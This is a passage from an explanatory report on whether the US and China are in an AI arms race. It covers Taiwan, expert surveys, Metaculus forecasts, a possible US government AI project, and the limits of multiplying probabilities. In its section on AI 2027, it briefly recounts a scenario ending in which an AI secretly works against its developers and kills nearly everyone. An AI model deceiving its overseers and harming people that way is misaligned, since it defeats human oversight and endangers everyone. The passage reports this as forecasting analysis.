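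If the American ban did pass, Chinese leaders could read the law and watch American courts enforce it, which would be better evidence of restraint than a promise from the president. American inspectors would also already be working inside the companies, and adding Chinese observers to an existing system would be easier than building a new one. But once the United States had stopped, it would have less to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint, and China, which is behind, would have a chance to overtake it. A ban that took effect only if China adopted a similar one would keep that bargaining power, but either government could then block restraint by doing nothing.

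China could impose a ban faster than the United States could, because Xi does not need approval from an independent legislature or courts. But Americans would find a Chinese ban harder to believe, because China has no independent press or courts to expose secret exceptions. Washington would therefore probably want inspections from the start.

### Taiwan

A crisis over Taiwan would very likely reduce the chance of an agreement. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to the island. The AI dialogue could end the same way. At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that he did not support Taiwanese independence. Their good relations have held so far, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics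 in Washington as threats to them.

A war would also slow AI by disrupting the supply of chips. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or an invasion could stop Nvidia's production for years. The United States would lose more new computing power than China, which already makes many of its own chips, although American companies would still have far more chips already installed. Growth in computing power could therefore fall sharply while relations between the two countries were at their most hostile. Each government would probably take the remaining chips for military work, and neither would let the other inspect them.

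A confrontation between the United States and China that ended without war might make an agreement to slow down more likely. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and the test ban between Washington and Moscow. But those came after two badly frightened leaders had found a way to compromise, and it would be reckless to count on that happening again.

The next opportunity for an agreement is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that AI matters so much to their competition that joint "aggressive action" would be very difficult. An agreement in Miami on which incidents require a warning, and who must respond, would be a modest step, but it would commit both governments to something specific.

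## How forecasters rate the scenario

Forecasters divide the arms-race scenario into smaller questions with clear answers, such as whether the two governments will sign an agreement by a given date, because two people could look back on the same events and disagree about whether they were an arms race. Most forecasters expect the rivalry to continue with little formal restraint. They disagree about how many developers will reach the frontier, and they have often been wrong about AI, so all of their numbers are rough.

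### From a scenario to a number

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe a way of turning a broad scenario into questions that statistics can answer. They tried it on Foretell, CSET's forecasting platform, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. They began with three scenarios for 2025:

| Scenario | US–China tensions | AI industry | What the world looks like |
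|---|---|---|---|
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | Rise | Booms | Economic and security goals keep colliding, and the Pentagon and AI companies are deeply divided |
| Virtually Integrated | Fall | Booms | Companies employ remote workers around the world |
| Domestic & Securitized | Rise | Declines | The economy is less global, and AI companies depend more on defence money |

They left out a world with lower tensions and a declining AI industry because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

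Next they chose "predictors", near-term developments that would point towards a scenario, such as rising tensions between the two countries. Nobody can measure tension directly, so they picked metrics that should move with it, including trade, visas, public opinion and military flights. The crowd forecast each metric, and Page and colleagues compared the forecast with a projection from past data. The difference, which they call "trend departure", measures how far the crowd expects a metric to depart from its past trend and is not a probability.

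The crowd expected trade between the United States and China to be worth $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Some statistics vary much more than others from year to year, so Page and colleagues divided the difference by the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range expected from past variation. The interval for 2021 was $156 billion, which gives a score of about 0.9. In 2019 trade had fallen $109 billion below its projection. This smaller shortfall was more surprising, with a score of 1.5, because trade had been steadier until then and the interval was only $71 billion.

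The crowd's forecasts for all four measures of tension gave these scores:

| Metric | Trend departure |
|---|---|
| Less trade between the United States and China | 0.9 |
| Fewer American O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) for Chinese citizens | 1.1 |
| More unfavourable public views of China | 0.5 |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 |

The average depends on each metric's weight. If trade had a weight of 50%, airspace incursions 10% and the other two metrics 20% each, the score would be 0.8. Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into one score for each scenario because they thought this would magnify errors without adding insight.

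### What had happened by 2025

The crowd favoured the two scenarios with rising tensions and, of those, slightly favoured the one in which AI also boomed. This was broadly right, as by 2025 the two countries were fighting over tariffs and chips while American investors were investing heavily in AI. The US government's indecision about selling Nvidia chips to China is a good example of conflict between economic and security goals. The predicted division between the Pentagon and the AI industry mostly did not appear, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 resembles it.

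But the trade forecast was badly wrong. American goods trade with China came to about $657 billion in 2021, roughly $150 billion more than the crowd expected and within about $10 billion of the simple projection. Trade did eventually fall, to just over $400 billion in 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, so the crowd was right about the direction but several years early. If the crowd had forecast 2021 correctly, the trade score would have been about zero and the average for tension 0.4.

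The largest trend departure on Foretell was 5.2, for remote software jobs, a predictor of the Virtually Integrated world. Remote work did spread, but tensions rose anyway, which shows that a predictor can come true without the rest of its scenario. The crowd underestimated trade with China but overestimated how many American AI papers would have Chinese co-authors, so its errors did not all lean toward conflict.

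### What foreign policy experts expect

In 2026, CFR asked its members and partner institutions what AI would look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Each respondent moved a slider between a world in which two or three actors could build frontier AI and one in which dozens could. Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected frontier AI to spread, and only 10 per cent chose a position near the middle. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal attribute the split to disagreement over whether frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute.

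Part of the split may come from the question's wording. "Actors" could mean states or companies, so two respondents who expected the same future could have put the slider in different places.

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also included a more precise question, with a choice between a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else, a duopoly with several near-peer states, "genuine multipolarity" with five or more actors at or near the frontier, and dominance by either the United States or China. CFR's written summary gives no percentages for this question, although the answers would be more informative about the arms-race scenario than the slider responses. Either kind of duopoly would fit the scenario, since several companies in each country could still be racing.

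Respondents agreed much more about governance. Over 80 per cent expected it to be fragmented, with the major countries following their own rules. Asked what would drive a binding international agreement if one emerged, respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China.

CFR also asked how particular events would change the outcome. Fifty-three per cent thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, perhaps because both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely. More than 60 per cent expected the same if a government nationalised a leading AI company. If these forecasts are right, a worsening rivalry would push the world towards two poles rather than many. Over 65 per cent thought a major open-source release would spread frontier AI.

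The survey is weak evidence of what experts in general think, because CFR invited people by email from its own networks and did not try to make the sample representative. Among those who said where they were based, 84 per cent were in North America and only 3 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides very little information about how Chinese experts see the future. Only 39 per cent considered themselves familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73 per cent for international relations.

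Age made a large difference. Only about a third of respondents aged 65 or older expected concentration, compared with about 57 per cent of those aged 35 to 64. The older group made up 41 per cent of the 231 people who gave their age, and the overall majority for spread depends on them. They may be right, but in a slightly younger sample the majority would have expected concentration.

The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in late 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 per cent expected the United States to lead the world in technological innovation in 2036, and 44 per cent expected China to. Aylward and colleagues take this as a sign that the two could be peers. But the responses would also split almost evenly if about half the respondents expected a huge American lead and the others a huge Chinese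 one, so the result doesn't show that they expected parity. The question also covered all technology, not just AI.

About nine in ten respondents expected the United States and China to compete in a bipolar or multipolar world, and 58 per cent expected AGI by 2036. Seventy per cent thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. If they are right, a crisis that could disrupt chip production and any AI agreement is more likely than not.

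Expert opinion can lag behind the evidence, though. Most respondents also expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, economists at the Atlantic Council, responded that this had been conventional wisdom before the pandemic but that forecasters had since changed their minds. Bloomberg Economics, for example, moved its forecast of when China's economy would overtake America's from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s.

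### Would Washington run the project?

A US government AI project could merge several American developers into one, and Beijing would be more likely to see American progress as a national effort aimed at China. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy how likely a government-led project was to build the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster. On average, they gave it a 34 per cent chance.

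The report defines that AI, which it calls AIR-10, by a hypothetical test. Some research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, while others would work for one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who did not know which team was which found the results equally good. A project counted as government-led only if the government could decide when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. Daily briefings for the White House, or a law requiring companies to share their models, would not be enough.

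The 34 per cent is also conditional on somebody in the United States building AIR-10 first, by the end of 2035. If the chance of that were 70 per cent, the chance that it happened and the government led the project would be about 24 per cent.

Participants thought a consortium of several laboratories was the most likely form of project, at 14 per cent. They gave 9 per cent to a single private contractor, 4 per cent each to a government laboratory and a nationalised company, and 3 per cent to legal compulsion. If the government led, they gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would be in control.

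The policy experts gave a government project a 40 per cent chance, and the forecasters gave it 28 per cent. Both groups were very unsure. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked them what range a perfectly informed forecaster's answer might fall in, and the average range was 11 to 61 per cent. Discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate, which suggests that the disagreement did not arise because some people knew facts that others lacked.

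Participants also saw what share of comparable past projects the US government had led. The share ranged from 23 per cent for important AI systems to 78 per cent for megaprojects, and weighting all five groups of projects equally gave an estimate of 59 per cent. The participants' much lower figure implies that they thought AI differed from most big technologies of the past. Some argued that a threat from China could force the US government to act. Others thought progress might be too fast, and AIR-10 too undramatic, for the government to react in time.

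In June 2026, Fortune (2026) discussed whether the US government might take stakes in AI companies, as it already had in the chipmaker Intel. A stake alone would not meet the workshop's definition, because a shareholder doesn't necessarily decide when a training run stops. According to a scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), national-security involvement in AI was growing by that month, but there was still no formal government AGI project.

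Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that confident predictions of a government project could be self-fulfilling if they led other countries to start their own. The missile gap posed the same danger, except that here the mistaken estimate would be about the future.

### The race in AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast of a race is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, the leading American company, OpenBrain, wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against its American competitors, and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

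In the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for compute. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese spies then steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By the time OpenBrain's own AI has made its research ten times faster, the Americans feel they can't risk pausing. In one ending, they carry on with an AI that is secretly working against them, and it eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they shut it down and build a safer one.

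The scenario becomes much more speculative in its later chapters. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page calls April 2027 the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments might do almost anything after that. The group has run more than 30 role-playing exercises that begin at this point, with China holding a stolen copy of the best American model. Most ended in superintelligence and a few in world war.

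The AI Futures Project has also checked its predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent by mid-2026. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the group dropped some old predictions in between, but both suggest that AI has progressed more slowly than in the scenario, though in much the same direction.

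The predictions about the race itself had mixed results:

| Prediction in AI 2027 | The group's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain's American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | Closer than predicted, with a lead of 0 to 2 months |
| The best Chinese company is about 6 months behind | Basically right; one index put the gap at about 4 months |
| China has about 12 per cent of AI compute | Still a reasonable estimate |
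| Beijing merges its AI projects and makes compute a priority | Apparently has not happened |

The technical predictions about China held up well, but the political one did not. In the scenario, Beijing reacts to American progress by reorganising its whole AI industry through a merger, which would turn commercial competition into an arms race between states. The group admits that it has no special expertise on China, and its main reason for inferring that the merger hasn't happened is that it would probably have heard about it. However, Chinese chips are spread across many developers, which also suggests that there has been no merger.

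FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed estimates to AI 2027, initially found the scenario far-fetched and expected superhuman coding AI to arrive later than it predicted. A year later, one of the company's forecasters wrote that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026). The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, moved its own dates later and then earlier again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, brought forward his median date for AI that makes human programmers unnecessary from late 2029 to mid-2028.

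### Forecasts of the gap and of a treaty

Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's forecasts, has turned milestones in AI 2027 into questions. Most of those about the race won't resolve until 2027 or later, so for now readers can only see how the forecasts have changed.

Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) collects forecasts of the American lead in AI on 1 January 2027. In October 2025 forecasters expected a lead of about 2.4 months on a test of AI research engineering, 2.9 on FrontierMath and 3.1 on a broader measure of ability. By June 2026 their forecasts had fallen to 2.0, 2.3 and 1.9 months.

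These forecasts will probably prove too low, given the lag of four to nine months in late 2026. The crowd may have extrapolated from the narrow gaps of early 2026, before American companies improved their defences against distillation. However, the question's benchmarks could still show a smaller lag than broader comparisons do. Forecasters also expected the United States to have a smaller but still commanding share of AI computing performance at the start of 2028, about 63 per cent compared with Segal's estimate of 75 per cent in May 2025.

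In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), the forecast for the period before 2029 rose only slightly, from 20 per cent in October 2025 to 23 per cent in June 2026. The workshop's estimate was higher, at 34 per cent, but it covered the period up to 2035 and only the first AI to pass a very high threshold. Metaculus forecasters had given 13 per cent on another definition of government control, "transformative AI" from a "government project".

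Forecasters think an agreement is less likely the more it would restrict the two countries:

| Outcome | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| New international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 countries, before 2029 | July 2026 | 35% |
| Both countries join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, by 2035 | August 2025 | 25% |
| The same, by 2030 | August 2025 | 16% |
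| The two countries agree to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% |

The 35 per cent figure comes from Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. Such an organisation would not need China's participation. The treaty figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. They were slightly higher a month earlier, at 19 per cent for 2030 and 30 per cent for 2035, in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024).

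All of these forecasts predate the autumn 2026 summits. An incident channel and a dialogue do not limit development, so the question forecast at 9 per cent remains open. The talks might justify a somewhat higher number, since governments that meet regularly on AI can at least discuss a limit, but new chip controls also came in the same months.

### Multiplying the conditions

Multiplying such forecasts can give the wrong probability for the whole scenario, because the events may affect one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that American and Chinese developers stay near parity until 2030, a 70 per cent chance that each government comes to see the other's progress as a threat, and an 80 per cent chance that both respond by speeding up. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, or 28 per cent.

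People often find a detailed scenario more convincing than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters who were asked about a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those who were asked about a break for any reason.

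But 28 per cent is correct only if the conditions are independent, or if the later numbers already assume that the earlier conditions have been met. Parity, fear and acceleration clearly affect one another. A close rival is more frightening than a distant one, and a frightened government is more likely to speed up. Fear could also end parity, if it led Washington to cut off the chips that Chinese developers need. In each row below, the overall chance of each condition is still 50, 70 and 80 per cent, but the connections between them differ:

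| How the conditions are related | Chance of parity | Chance of fear, given parity | Chance of speeding up, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 70% | 80% | 28% |
| They reinforce one another | 50% | 90% | 95% | 43% |
| They work against one another | 50% | 50% | 70% | 18% |

The same three overall chances are compatible with an even wider range of answers, from zero to 50 per cent. The answer can't exceed 50 per cent because parity is one of the three conditions, and its overall chance is 50 per cent.

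The result also depends on how many steps the scenario is divided into. Six steps with an 80 per cent chance each give 26 per cent, while ten give 11 per cent, so a sceptic can make almost any future look unlikely by listing more steps. The 28 per cent figure would also leave out dangerous races that begin in other ways. For example, a country that had fallen far behind might start a crash programme because parity had ended.

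### How good forecasters have been on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, for a tournament about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the first results. AI did much better than they expected on three language-model benchmarks and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7 per cent chance and experts 24.6 per cent. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

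The superforecasters' misses also show the danger of treating outcomes as independent. They gave the four outcomes chances of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 per cent. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000. But one mistaken belief, that AI would improve slowly, is enough to explain every miss. Forecasts about the US–China race could likewise all be wrong if forecasters misjudge how fast AI will advance.

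Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. AI Futures Project reports that forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 88 per cent, but it reached only 81. The same forecasters underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies by about half. Bold predictions about AI's limits have held up poorly, however. The forecaster behind *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had predicted that AI probably would not play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, but by August that already seemed wrong.

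Predictions about the structure of the industry have a mixed record too. Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that open models would fade from competition. *How did Leo do?* rates this prediction "wrong" because DeepSeek and Qwen models were about three to six months behind the frontier. He underestimated followers' ability to keep up, which is one of the conditions for a long race. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its year-ahead predictions since 2018. Nobody can tell whether that is good without a probability for each prediction, because getting half right is impressive if they were all unlikely.

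In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But it did not clearly beat assuming that current trends would continue, and neither did the Foretell crowd's forecasts on trade in 2021. China's lag behind the United States in AI averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025, so a forecast that departs from that trend, such as near-equality or a collapse in Chinese progress, needs strong evidence. The two governments have never agreed by treaty to limit AI development, so a low probability is a sensible starting point for forecasts of such a treaty.

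Trends are least useful for forecasting when something breaks them, and the most dangerous versions of the scenario involve a break, such as a war over Taiwan or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Past accuracy is also a weak guide to whose warnings to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to their views of long-term risk.

Political forecasts made in mid-2026 may also depend on assumptions about AI progress that have since changed. The Metaculus crowd's median date for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 by July. A government that expects general AI in four years has much more reason to seize control of a company, start a race or negotiate a limit than one that expects it in seven. Forecasters who gave a US–China limit a 9 per cent chance in June may have assumed that leaders would have more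 time to decide.
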